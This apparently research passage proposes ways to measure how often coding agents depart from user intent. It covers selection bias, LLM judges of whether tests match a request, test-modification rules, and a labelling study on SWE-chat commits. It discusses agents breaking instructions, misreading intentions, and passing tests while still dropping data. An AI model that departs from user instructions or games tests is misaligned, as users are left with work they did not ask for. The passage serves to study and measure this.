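A test built from repairs covers only the departures that people found. A new agent could keep the archived orders but drop a column from the file and still pass. The result would measure only how often an agent repeats known departures, not how often it follows the user's intent overall. SWE-WhatIf has a similar limitation, because it assumes that users accepted anything they didn't object to.

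Choosing test items from an agent's recorded departures also makes that agent look worse than it was. Suppose it would break each of the chosen instructions in half of its attempts. Its record on these items shows 100% departures, because researchers chose only cases where it departed. If they ran it again, it would depart on about half of them. A new agent with the same departure rate would seem like a great improvement over the record, although it was no better than the original agent. Researchers should therefore rerun the original agent, several times if possible, and use those runs as the baseline.

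### Tests that do not match the request

Even a carefully chosen item gives wrong scores if its test checks for something the user didn't ask for. The Qwen Team built a judge, a language model agent that reads a task, explores the project and rates whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Measured against human labels, the judge's F1 score was 91 to 95 out of 100 for clarity but only 75 to 81 for matching, depending on the version.

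To judge whether a task's instructions are clear, the judge mainly has to understand the instructions and the project. To judge whether the tests match the instructions, it also has to work out what the tests check, and mismatches can be subtle. *The Verification Horizon* gives examples of tests that checked unrelated functions or expected a spelling mistake in the output. The judge did best on matching when it could also see the official fix. It is therefore useful for sorting candidate tasks, but a person should make the final decision. Tasks that a model never solved were also much more likely to be faulty, so a task that every agent fails is worth rechecking.

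Tests based on later repairs can also check for changes that weren't part of the original request. If the programmer restored the archived orders in June and also renamed the exported file, a test written from C4 might check for the new name, which nobody had mentioned in May. The test's author should work from the original request and use the repair only to identify what went wrong.

UserSWE allows a test to be modified when it is too strict. In one task, the test called a battery function by the name used in the official fix, but the agent had given the same function another name. A modified test must pass on the agent's code and still fail on the original code, and a second model, from a different company, reviews the change. Across all runs, the framework accepted 51.2% of requests to modify a test. A test for departures from user intent would need a similar process, since there are many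 ways to speed up an export without losing orders.

### A study that would answer the question

None of this establishes how often a traced commit departs from user intent. To find out, researchers would need to compare the results of tracing methods that don't use the conversations with judgments of the same commits by people who have read them.

SWE-chat is the obvious public source. If its checkpoints are spread evenly across sessions, about 26,000 of them come from sessions where Baumann and colleagues could match the committed code cleanly. The study should use only commits that contain agent-written code and have at least six months of later history, so the newest commits may not qualify until 2027. It should also limit the number of commits from Entire's own repository, which supplies a large share of the sessions.

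One team would search the later history for repairs and trace them back, using both Claude Code and the original SZZ. The search should cover changes that replace or remove a feature as well as bug fixes, or it will miss cases like the pagination one. This team must not see the conversations, so someone would first have to delete any logs stored in the repository and remove Entire's identifiers from the commit messages.

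The researchers would then randomly draw 400 traced commits and 1,000 commits that no repair was traced to, and shuffle them together. Two members of a second team would read each commit and its session log up to that point, without seeing later history, and independently choose one of four labels: a broken instruction, a misread intention, no departure, or impossible to tell. They would then read the rest of the session and record a second label, because users' reactions often reveal what they meant. The main comparison should exclude repairs made within the same session, since the log would describe them.

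At 15 minutes per reader, labelling 1,400 commits would take about 700 hours, roughly as long as Herzig and colleagues spent classifying bug reports.

After both teams had submitted their answers, someone else would check whether each repair had fixed the labeled departure. Otherwise, if a commit broke an instruction and also introduced an unrelated crash, fixing only the crash would count as a success for tracing.

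The main measures would be:

- precision, the share of traced commits where the repair fixed a departure
- recall, the share of all committed departures that tracing found
- the share of commits with any departure in each group, adjusted for the size and age of the commits
- how often the two readers agreed, and how often they could not tell

To calculate recall, the researchers would have to correct for the sample having a much higher proportion of traced commits than the full collection. If tracing flagged 5% of the 26,000 commits, 1,300 would be traced and 24,700 would not. Suppose repairs had fixed departures in 33% of the traced commits, and 5% of the others contained departures. Tracing would then have found about 430 commits with departures and missed 1,235, for a recall of about 26%.

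The researchers should decide in advance what would count as success. These thresholds seem reasonable:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Precision of at least 80% | Tracing can label departures without the conversations |
| Precision of about 33%, with departures in about 5% of the other commits | Tracing gives a good shortlist, but people still need to read the requests |
| Departures no more common in traced commits than in others of similar size and age | Tracing is no help in finding departures |
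| Readers often disagree or cannot tell | The logs are not good enough to test the method |

The second result would match the earlier estimate for Claude Code and give the researchers about 130 confirmed departures that they could turn into test items.
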